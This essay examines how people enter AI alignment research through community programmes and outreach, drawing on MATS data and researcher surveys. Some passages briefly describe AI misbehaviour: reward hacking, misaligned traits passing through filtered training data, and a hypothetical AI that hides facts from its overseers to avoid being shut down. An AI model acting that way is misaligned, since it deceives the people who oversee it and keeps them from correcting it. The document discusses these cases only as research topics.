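# How recruitment into AI alignment research shapes what newcomers lack

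## How people enter alignment research and what the work asks of them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers law, policy and computer security. Most alignment work today is experimental, and most of the experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page from the training fellowship MATS, lists projects that OpenAI researchers will supervise. One line of work concerns reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Another concerns programs that approve or refuse a coding agent's requests for wider access to a computer. Others examine a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs of what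 it will do.

### Three kinds of competence

A newcomer needs several abilities for this work and can easily have one without the others. A project from the fellowship that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs for aspiring safety researchers illustrates the differences. As Anthropic describes it, the fellows had a "teacher" model that was fond of owls generate sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student became fond of owls too. Misaligned behaviour was passed on in the same way. The effect persisted despite rigorous filtering of the data, and it appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

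*Engineering skill* is the ability to build, run and debug machine-learning experiments and the software around them. In the owl study, it covers generating the numbers, writing the filter, training the student model, and making sure that no words about birds slipped into the training file, because that bug would look the same as a discovery.

*Risk context* is knowledge of how advanced AI might cause severe harm, which research might reduce that harm, and why. Someone without it could run the owl experiment flawlessly and see the result as only a curiosity. Knowing that developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and rely on filters to keep bad behaviour out, would lead a researcher to repeat the experiment with misalignment in place of owls and check whether it gets through.

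*Research taste* is judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and which experiment to run next. Dozens of experiments could follow the first owl result, but most, such as trying other animals or longer sequences, are dull. Giving the student a different base model is a better choice, because if the effect vanishes, the experimenter has learnt something about its cause. MATS, which interviewed hiring managers and research leads in late 2025, similarly describes taste as picking promising directions, scoping projects well, and setting priorities without constant guidance.

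Knowledge of AI risk and research taste overlap, because which alignment question is worth pursuing depends partly on which harms are likely. But a person can know the arguments about AI risk well and still propose experiments that could not settle anything, and a researcher can have excellent taste in experiments without having thought about catastrophe.

How much engineering skill the work requires depends on the employer, and the large AI companies require a lot. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) warns that many developers would "risk drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, replied that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without research engineers.

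AI coding tools are also changing what engineering skill consists of. People MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI agents, while junior engineers often accept it. Nobody measured this, but if it is true, engineering skill now depends less on writing code and more on judging it.

### From first contact to a job

People usually enter alignment research in steps. They first encounter the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous through a book, podcast, friend or event. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, counts university groups, conferences and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours among the projects that build up the field. Such projects seem to matter a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in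 the field, over 60% of whom named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. That figure leaves out people who attended a course and went back to their old jobs, and it doesn't measure how many respondents would have entered the field anyway.

Newcomers next take an introductory course or join a reading group, where they discuss the main arguments over several weeks. BlueDot Impact runs the standard courses. Those who want to do technical work then attend a *bootcamp*, a course of a few weeks at most, usually full-time, that teaches practical machine-learning skills. The bootcamp people in the field mention most is ARENA. ML4Good runs shorter, residential bootcamps that last nine days and take about 20 people, with free tuition, meals and accommodation. Some of these teach governance instead of technical skills.

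In a *fellowship*, a newcomer does research under a mentor for a few months. Pivotal, a London programme, lasts nine weeks. Each fellow has one weekly meeting with an outside mentor and another with a research manager who helps with scope and obstacles, and works alongside about 25 peers on related problems. Strong projects can be extended by up to six months. MATS is similar but lasts ten weeks. For autumn 2026 it offered fellows $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. After a fellowship, newcomers may find a job at a company, a non-profit or a university.

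In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, described the usual path as BlueDot, then ARENA, then SPAR (a mentored research programme run by Kairos), then MATS, then a junior research post. Few people need every step, and some use none. Interviewees in the MATS study of late 2025 reported that the big AI companies fill many of the jobs that put safety techniques into products with engineers they already employ. These engineers may never have joined a reading group.

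### Two routes, and the people who travel both

Roughly speaking, people enter alignment research by two routes. On the *community route*, a person becomes concerned about AI risk through university groups, reading groups, forums or introductory courses, and then learns the technical skills. For example, a second-year student might join a discussion group, become worried, and learn to train neural networks to help. On the *outreach route*, a person first trains in machine learning or software and is introduced to safety later, by someone such as a recruiter or a researcher at an academic conference.

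Real careers can combine academia and the community's programmes in less orderly ways. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* introduces one fellow who has a doctorate in pluralistic alignment (how to align AI with people whose values differ), has completed two technical fellowships and teaches BlueDot courses. Another wrote a doctorate on the role of context in vision models and now studies how committees of language models respond to persuasion. The first fellow has spent so long in both academia and the programmes that it may be pointless to ask which came first.

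Some people fit neither type. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to move into the field, who had an average of 15 years of experience in technology, law, government and elsewhere. Like people who come through outreach, they had first trained in something else, but many had come to the field out of their own concern about AI. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. By the time they meet an employer, they have had much the same introduction to the field as the student.

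### How the programmes grew

The order in which these institutions appeared helps explain why the community route is the better built of the two. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, describes a period before 2016 in which writers argued that the problem existed. This period included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the forum LessWrong, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned some of the worries into machine-learning questions. From about 2016 to 2021, the most engaged readers built organisations. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They set up university groups, conferences and a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the first version of MATS began.

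Acelas argues that when language models drew wide attention from 2022, the field already had a body of arguments and a community that could turn interest into careers. MATS opened applications to anyone in summer 2022. Kairos started in mid-2024 by supporting university groups, then took over SPAR.

Acelas calls this a simplified story and offers no data on who entered when, though the dates fit. If the account is right, the people who designed the early courses had mostly entered the field because the arguments persuaded them, and it would be natural for them to build a system for newcomers who were already persuaded and needed training. Engineers who have the training but still need persuading are a later concern.

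Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through about 20 research fellowship programmes in 2026, and about 300 to go through the seven or so fellowships for managers, organisers and other non-research staff. They estimated that a few thousand researchers already worked in AI safety, so a single year's research fellows would equal a large share of that number.

The estimate is rough. The two organisations published it while arguing for a new programme for non-researchers, and it covers policy research as well as technical work. It also counts places rather than people, and some people take more than one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces over 600 alumni of nine fellowships and finds that more than 10% went on to another fellowship. The places also differ between programmes. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS takes about 120 fellows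 per cohort, or about 360 a year at its new pace of three cohorts. Most of the places must therefore be in other programmes. SPAR, which Kairos calls the largest research training programme in the field, probably accounts for many of them.

Applications have grown faster than places. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only those who finished every stage, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

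### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

People in the field describe the kinds of researcher a newcomer might become using three types that yams and colleagues, writing for MATS, drew from 31 interviews. A *Connector* is strong in new ideas and links theory to experiment, as does Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. An *Iterator* is strong in fast experiments and learns what to do next from each result. The main example is Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. An *Amplifier* knows enough to do research but contributes most by managing and communicating. Yams and colleagues name no individual Amplifier, but they say that MATS's own staff are mostly of this type. In the discussion below the post, one co-author said that a good manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

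These labels describe what a researcher is best at and are a poor guide to what the person lacks. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and Iterators can develop taste by running a great many of them. Parts of the MATS account do suggest a link between the labels and the routes, with Connectors coming from the community and Iterators from industry. According to the account, Iterators have almost always proved themselves in other fields first, often as productive engineers, and the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. But the labels are based on an interpretation of interviews, and no test assigns people to them. Experienced researchers often fit none of them neatly, as the account acknowledges.

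### The two-gap hypothesis

Many people in the field think that how newcomers enter alignment research affects what they lack, and the strongest version of this hypothesis is that the route determines it. In that version, people from the community route know why the work matters but cannot build well enough to do it, while people from the outreach route build well but do not know which problems matter or why. Neither gap closes by itself, so a programme should find out how each newcomer arrived and teach what they lack.

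For that to hold, at least the following would have to be true:

1. Most newcomers belong recognisably to one route. If the typical entrant resembles the ERA fellow who has a doctorate and two fellowships behind him and now teaches BlueDot courses, the hypothesis is about a minority.

2. The two groups differ in opposite directions, on the same measures and at the same career stage. An engineer with ten years in industry will build better than a second-year student whatever either of them has read about AI risk, and that difference is one of age and practice.

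3. The routes produce the difference, and later filters do not. A fellowship that admits people for either strong arguments or strong code could end up with two lopsided groups even if its applicants showed no such pattern.

4. The gaps limit the research. If the scarce thing is taste, or mentors with time to spare, then better code from one group and more reading by the other would change little.

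5. The gaps last. The two need not close at the same speed. According to yams and colleagues, a capable empirical researcher from outside the field can still need six months or more of further training, and they think good judgement about AI risk comes only from long practice and regular debate with others. Basic familiarity with the arguments takes a few weeks of reading. So the hypothesis could be true of people on the day they arrive and false of the same people by the end of a fellowship, or true throughout for one route and not for the other.

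## Recruitment through communities concerned with AI risk

The claim that people who arrive through these communities are weak at engineering concerns what they practise between first meeting the arguments about AI risk and starting technical work, and whether anyone looks at their code during that time.

### First contact and the reading group

The best figures on first contact come from a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, which *The case for AI safety capacity building work* breaks down by answer. Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), the effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk (11%). Only 2% named MATS, which was still new. The figures give only a rough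 picture of how alignment researchers got started, because the respondents included policy staff and organisers as well as researchers, and Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

University groups reach a more technical audience than their reputation suggests. *AI safety university groups* (2022), a guide for student organisers, recommends advertising to computer science students through department mailing lists. Its author would leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity, and thinks many students sign up because they want to learn about deep learning. So at least some participants were already on their way to becoming engineers, although the course requires no background in computing.

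Most groups in 2022 ran AGI Safety Fundamentals or something close to it. Participants spent about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. After an introduction to machine learning, they covered existential risk, several research areas including reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will approve of), and careers.

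Participants do well in this format by attending, doing the reading, restating arguments and finding flaws in them. These abilities matter, and they make up most of *risk context*. A student who learns about reward modelling this way can explain why a system trained on human approval might learn to flatter. But she has never trained one, so she has never watched a model improve for two days and then found that it was exploiting a formatting quirk in her data. The discussion would not show whether she could have found the quirk.

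Some of the later steps reward the same abilities. Many workshops select on written answers, and *Lateral workshop applications* criticises applicants who seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers. It tells future applicants that the organisers care about thoughtfulness and have no interest in memorised language. Assessors can run a script to see whether it works, but it is hard to tell from a page of prose whether someone understands an argument or has only picked up the vocabulary.

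People may also go from reading to applying for positions without much practice in between. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals. The vast majority meant to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Many planned more reading, and many planned to start or finish a degree, which could include a lot of programming.

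Newcomers' engineering skill therefore goes untested only for a short time, until they reach a bootcamp or take a fellowship's coding test. If they stop before then, neither they nor anyone else finds out how well they can build.

### Why groups discuss more than they build

Discussion groups are easy to run. A facilitator who meets with four to six people for ninety minutes a week spends 15 to 23 minutes per participant. Facilitators need to know the readings but have a written guide, and the 2022 guide to university groups suggests recruiting them from the hundreds of people who had already taken the course. Each cohort can therefore supply facilitators for the next. The group can leave a question open if nobody can answer it.

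When a student's training run fails, someone has to look at the code, work out whether the fault lies in the data, the model or the idea, and suggest what to try next. Only an experienced researcher can do that reliably, and such people have research of their own. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe this constraint in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, in which 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows. Of the mentors who answered a survey, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. MATS regarded mentor time as its limiting constraint and said that it would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Money matters too, as MATS now offers each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, far more than a reading group costs to run.

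An organiser with volunteers and a small budget will sensibly run discussions, and the members will get better at discussing. *AI safety university groups* acknowledges that this leaves something out. The guide counts helping members gain skills as one of a group's two main purposes, but most of its practical advice is to point members to existing courses and encourage them. It notes the gap between knowing what to do and doing it, and mentions that a Stanford group planned to close this gap with shared working sessions and goals that members set for one another.

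Some groups did more. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* was written by someone who helped run the MIT group, supported Harvard's, and helped with two bootcamps for university students, modelled on one created by Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory. So the lack of practice comes more from cost than from any principle, and groups with enough money and staff can remedy it.

### What application scores predicted at Yale and LSE

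Effective altruism groups at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE) have each tested whether their application scores identified good participants. Their fellowships introduced students to effective altruism, rather than alignment research, through readings and discussion, and neither group measured whether anyone could write code. The tests are relevant because AI safety groups adopted the same format, and because almost no other group in these communities has published one.

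Organisers at Yale interviewed each fellowship applicant, scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and admitted roughly the top 15 to each cohort. Several people who had barely got in became very active, so the organisers ranked the fellows in each cohort by how involved they had become with the group, from president at the top to "never to be seen again" at the bottom.

| Cohort | People interviewed | Rank correlation between interview score and later involvement | 95% confidence interval |
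|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The correlations are close to zero, and the organisers stopped using the scores to choose between applicants. The intervals are so wide, though, that there could still be a useful relationship. The organisers could compare only people they had admitted, which tends to weaken a correlation (range restriction), although in the two spring cohorts they had admitted most of those they interviewed.

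LSE's group had too many applicants to interview individually, so it interviewed them online in groups of four to six. Each group discussed an article and some problems while a facilitator took notes. LSE's group rejected about 60% of applicants. Among those admitted, each standard deviation increase in total application score was associated with an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations in overall performance, though this only just reached the loosest conventional threshold for significance. The group interview accounted for nearly all of this association. The interview score also predicted how well fellows contributed to the fellowship's discussions, with a coefficient of 0.74, but the written application did not.

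Prior familiarity with effective altruism predicted applicants' overall performance. Their grades and achievements, which the organisers had scored as "prospects", did not, and neither did their scores for altruism, open-mindedness or commitment. Fitting the weights for each quality by regression raised the share of variation in performance explained from 35% to 69%, but extra variables always improve the fit within a sample, and this was one small cohort from one term.

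The LSE result is unsurprising because the interview was itself a discussion, so it predicted how well people would do in the fellowship's discussions. If the same principle holds for technical work, a group that wants to find good experimenters would need to watch people run experiments, and a group that selects on conversation would have little idea whom it was missing. Yale's measure of success has a related problem, since a student who lost touch with the group to spend two years learning to train neural networks would have ranked near the bottom. The organisers acknowledged that some former fellows might have stayed away because they were busy with other valuable projects.

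### Why the field had few engineers in 2021

Much of the belief that the AI safety community lacks engineers goes back to the post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same.

Jones's explanation was that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was capable enough to show early versions of some of the problems, so researchers could run experiments. These needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had developed the skills to write it, as Anthropic noticed when it tried to hire. A count of milestones in the field's history, reported in *A genealogy of AI safety*, is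 consistent with this explanation. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of milestones in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

Jones listed only two firm requirements for Anthropic's engineering jobs: being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Caring about AI safety was desirable, but some of the engineers already there had not cared about it when they joined. He suggested that readers ask themselves whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work. When he met people in person, he also tested them by asking for their thoughts on AI and the future. A commenter objected that this question would favour people who speak well, whether or not they can code. Jones replied that he meant it only as a way for engineers to assess themselves.

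The comments also show that many people who came through the community knew they needed more engineering practice and wanted to learn. One self-taught programmer wrote that Redwood had been surprised to get 500 applications for its first bootcamp. The commenter had spent four years looking for a way in, and thought the community had told people that AI was an emergency while implying that only elite programmers in the right city could help. Others offered to organise a self-taught version of the bootcamp for people Redwood had rejected, and one of them set up an online group for it.

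If Jones was right, the shortage had less to do with how people entered the field than with when. Someone who joined in 2017 to work on the philosophy of rational agents had little reason to learn how to run code across hundreds of machines, whereas a student who joined in 2024 would have seen from any job advertisement that the work was experimental. The gap should therefore have narrowed as new people arrived. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time technical researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. On those figures, at least half of the technical workforce of 2025 came after Jones wrote. The count covers a list of known organisations and is well below the few thousand researchers that Kairos and Constellation estimated, but a larger total would make the newcomers' share larger, unless the earlier count missed just as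 many.

Jones's post is good evidence about hiring at one company in 2021, but it was also a recruitment notice, so Jones had a reason to emphasize the need for engineers.

### The dispute over university groups

Critics of university groups have made two different complaints, one of which is about efficiency. Not long after Jones's post, an organiser argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a student society was a poor way to find technical talent. The organiser estimated that fewer than 1% of its members would ever get a job in AI safety, and said that recent technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood had drawn about a hundred applicants per place, most of them badly underqualified. The organiser proposed building a recruitment programme for those jobs instead, and leaving introductory teaching to a central course that any student could join.

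Several people disagreed. One argued that the companies' advertisements had asked for little more than broad knowledge and enthusiasm, so the flood of unsuitable applicants reflected the advertisements more than the community. This person added that general AI clubs flourish at many universities even though good AI jobs are scarce, and nobody thinks the clubs are pointless. They had helped start a group at Georgia Tech the year before, and it already had more than 35 people in its AI safety course. Another commenter knew of three leaders in the field who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree, and worried that strict requirements would deter such people.

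The other complaint is that groups persuade people faster than they teach them. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group recalls asking participants, in the last week of an introductory fellowship, which problem they thought most pressing. Two named AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, which the former president took as a sign that something had probably gone wrong. Five people at one university can't show how common this is, but it is plausible that it happens elsewhere, because a facilitator who thinks AI is the most important problem has little reason to challenge a newcomer who agrees.

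A common response is to make the groups more technical. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* argues from experience at several universities that AI safety groups attract people with more relevant skills than general effective altruism groups do, because many engineers who care about AI don't share the movement's wider philosophy. It adds that members who work directly on AI safety build more skill and knowledge, and that professors and graduate students are more willing to take part. The post relies more on impressions than data. But *Why EA community building*, which defends the general groups, also grants that talking directly about AI safety seems the most straightforward way to get people to work on it, so the two sides largely agree on the question of technical talent.

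### Whether community entrants are weak engineers

Over roughly four cohorts of MATS, a fellowship fed by these communities, only about 20% of fellows were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Some people in the field instead describe community recruitment as bringing in mainly bright beginners, with effective altruism clubs as the main source of alignment researchers and ordinary science students as the typical recruits. In one MATS application round, personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, followed in order by posts on X, AI safety courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and student groups.

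Rocket and colleagues report that of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, 28% had a doctorate or were working towards one, 30% had reached master's level, and 38% had or were taking a bachelor's degree. MATS also asked fellows what they would have been doing if they had not joined, and allowed more than one answer. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, which sounds closest to the community route. But 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment.

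The pool of applicants looks similar and may have become more qualified. Figures in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) show the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rising from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, and the bachelor's share falling from 44% to 35%. The commentary beneath the figures describes the opposite trend, possibly because of the tenth cohort, whose doctoral share appears as 8% in a row that adds up to only 75%. The figures for the sixth to ninth cohorts are more trustworthy, but the rise is modest, and a doctorate is a poor proxy for engineering skill. MATS reports the level of applicants' degrees but not the subject, so these figures don't show whether most applicants now come from computer science.

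The one direct measure of programming skill is a general coding test that MATS paid an outside company to give some applicants to its experimental projects for winter 2023–24. Of those tested, 15% got a perfect score, compared with 40% of those MATS accepted. Mentors used the test to choose fellows, so the higher figure largely reflects their choices. MATS could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and those selected for testing may not represent the whole pool. The test did not measure machine-learning skill.

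How someone first encountered AI safety can be a misleading guide to their technical training. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes the career of Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied computer science alongside cognitive science, took a master's in machine learning, and began a doctorate in the subject as preparation for safety work. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo soon afterwards. He came in through the community, but his training resembles that of someone a recruiter might have met at a machine-learning conference. Another contributor became convinced at school that human-level AI was coming. He learnt practical machine learning at university, and was later offered a teaching post at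 Redwood's bootcamp with three weeks to master the material. The author picked these people because their careers went well, so they show that the community route can produce strong engineers, but not how often it does.

None of the data compare the two routes directly. Professionals at MATS may have come through outreach, forums or both, and MATS expects all applicants to be familiar with AI risk already. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) found that the number of earlier AI safety programmes an applicant had joined barely predicted whether a mentor would want them, so a long history in the community is not strong evidence for or against an applicant.

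The engineering half of the two-gap hypothesis therefore looks strongest for the field as Jones described it in 2021, and for people who have taken a reading course and gone no further. It looks weak for people who get into selective fellowships, many of whom already had years of technical training or employment. MATS's inference that the field attracts too many inexperienced Connectors could still be true of the thousands who apply and don't get in. MATS has asked applicants how they heard of the programme and has tested some of them on coding, so it may be able to check this by comparing the scores of applicants from student groups and forums with everyone else's.

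## Outreach to machine-learning researchers and experienced professionals

The other half of the two-gap hypothesis is that people recruited through outreach lack risk context. If outreach is the cause, they must lack this context when they are approached, and the outreach must fail to provide it.

### What each kind of approach passes on

A one-to-one conversation can teach the most, because the listener can object and get an answer. But it seldom lasts more than an hour, and there may never be a second one. Conference events reach more people for less time each. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes taking an introductory poster to a symposium of about 150 doctoral students in machine learning and then to a bootcamp of about 200. Someone who stops at a poster might hear one example of how a model could go wrong and take away a link.

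Researchers who enter the field through grants mostly learn a topic. A funder lists the problems it will pay for, and applicants explain how their work fits. A professor who wins a grant to make models harder to trick has learnt what the funder counts as a good result, but may never have asked why the funder cares about the problem.

People recruited for their skills learn the least about alignment before they start. Jones wrote in 2021 that some of Anthropic's engineers had not cared about safety when they joined. They could learn the reasons to care from colleagues afterwards, unlike a professor who has a grant but no such colleagues.

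### What an hour's conversation changed

The most detailed evidence on conversations comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. According to the project's *Interviews* page, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the interviews were paid, loosely scripted video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, arranged by cold email. The email did not mention AI safety, so concern about it should not have affected who replied. Few people replied, though, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

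Gates put two arguments to each researcher. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. For example, an AI chief executive might be told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express that instruction in mathematics. The second was that these systems will have reasons to avoid being shut down. The same AI might leave awkward facts out of a memo so that its human overseers don't stop it. Gates asked whether each argument was valid, and asked some researchers whether they would work on alignment.

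A colleague tagged most of the transcripts for common responses, with help and occasional corrections from Gates, who did not check every tag. Neither worked blind. Under a generous rule, anyone who called one of the two arguments valid at any point counted as accepting that argument. By that rule, 55 people accepted the first argument and 40 did not. But 58 people had called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 55 had called it both valid and invalid within the hour.

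Accepting the argument had little to do with wanting to work on the problem. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the first argument said no to alignment research, as did 69% of those who did not accept it. Gates tended to skip the question with sceptics to avoid annoying them, so the sceptics who did answer were probably more sympathetic than the rest, and the true difference may be larger. Of the 55 people who gave any answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them wanted to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. Some others said yes but meant that they already worked on the safety of current systems, which wasn't what Gates had asked about.

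Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for characteristics that predicted who would be receptive. The clearest was a belief that very general AI would eventually arrive. Nobody who thought it never would was interested in working on alignment. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 across 67 people. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would look significant by chance. Gates also advised readers not to trust the comparisons between subfields.

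Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect (correlation of 0.49), but their views on the arguments did not predict one.

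None of the 12 people who did something new had expressed interest in alignment research. If interested people had acted as often as those who said they weren't interested, about three of the interested people would have done something new, so this result could easily be due to chance. It still suggests that enthusiasm in a conversation is a poor predictor of what someone will do next.

These are high figures for a single conversation. But the researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them, a yes-or-no question can't show what they now believed, and there was no comparison group. Someone could truthfully report a lasting effect because they now thought AI was moving faster than expected, yet have no idea which research might help.

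### How the case changes on its way to the listener

Hobbhahn's account dates from October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, when many academics were hearing about alignment for the first time. He had spoken to between 100 and 200 people, depending on what counts as a conversation, mostly doctoral students and mostly in Tübingen. They were more open than he had expected. Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, though he had talked to only a handful of professors.

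He found that people took him less seriously when he began with the risk of extinction, so he learnt to begin with a technical problem, such as models that nobody can understand or control, and to mention extinction only if asked. He also learnt to suggest work close to the listener's own research. To someone in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, he would suggest work on designing the rewards. Gates drew much the same lesson from the interviews, which was to offer concrete projects close to people's existing work.

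This advice is sensible, but it may also be how risk context gets lost. A doctoral student who takes up interpretability because neural networks are hard to understand has a good reason to do the work, but no particular reason to study how a model represents the fact that someone is testing it rather than how it represents French verbs. The first bears much more directly on whether a model could deceive its developers, which she would have known if she had heard the argument that Hobbhahn learnt to leave out.

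Hobbhahn wrote that many academics were more eager to make their topic sound like safety than to change their research, and he admitted having done the same. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute rarely changed course. He thought incentives explained much of this, because doctoral students needed publications and knew that safety was not yet an established academic field.

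His account also reflects a particular time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until recently most academics dismissed alignment. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The article adds that safety research is gaining ground as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream.

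An academic who wants to publish on safety now has many more familiar problems to choose from. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of published safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Some years had fewer than 50 papers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction is clear. Finding a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave, or building a filter that prevents this, is close to ordinary machine learning, and a researcher could publish several papers on these problems without encountering the arguments that first motivated the field.

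### How many researchers know the basic ideas

In 2022, 76% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Severin Field asked in more detail in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it (the two lowest points on the scale). It leaves out two elementary machine-learning terms that almost everyone knew.

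| Idea | What it means | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% | 80% |
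| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. More respondents had therefore heard of it than the abstract suggests, though most still knew little about the idea, which many arguments about AI risk depend on.

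Part of the gap is probably vocabulary. Around two in five respondents barely knew two textbook terms from their own discipline, so it is not so surprising if they didn't know a term from another. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who knew the terms did hold somewhat different beliefs. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that people who already worry about AI read more about it.

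Safety researchers in the survey rated themselves more familiar with safety concepts than academics and people in industry did, and slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. This seems to fit the two-gap hypothesis, but there were only ten safety researchers, and most came from the ERA fellowship, which also funded the survey. The ratings also don't measure practical skill, since someone can know what a Markov random field is and be unable to debug a training run.

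The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about technology, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment. The fourth was a magazine article on misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Gates's conversations seem to have had a larger effect, perhaps because people could argue back. However, Gates asked people whether they had been affected, whereas Field compared their ratings before and after reading.

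The two surveys suggest that familiarity has grown. In 2022, only 41% of Gates's interviewees had even heard of alignment, while about 70% of Field's academics later knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The size of the change is uncertain because Gates interviewed people face to face, while Field used an online form that people interested in safety may have been more willing to fill in. Some growth is very likely, though, because AI risk has received much more public attention since 2022.

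### Experienced professionals who come on their own

Most of the 18 experienced professionals in the 2026 interview study had sought out the field without being approached. The study also included interviews with seven leaders of organisations and specialists in finding talent. The professionals' accounts mostly concern operations, policy and management rather than research. Thirteen people said that moving into the field was the most complicated career change they had attempted.

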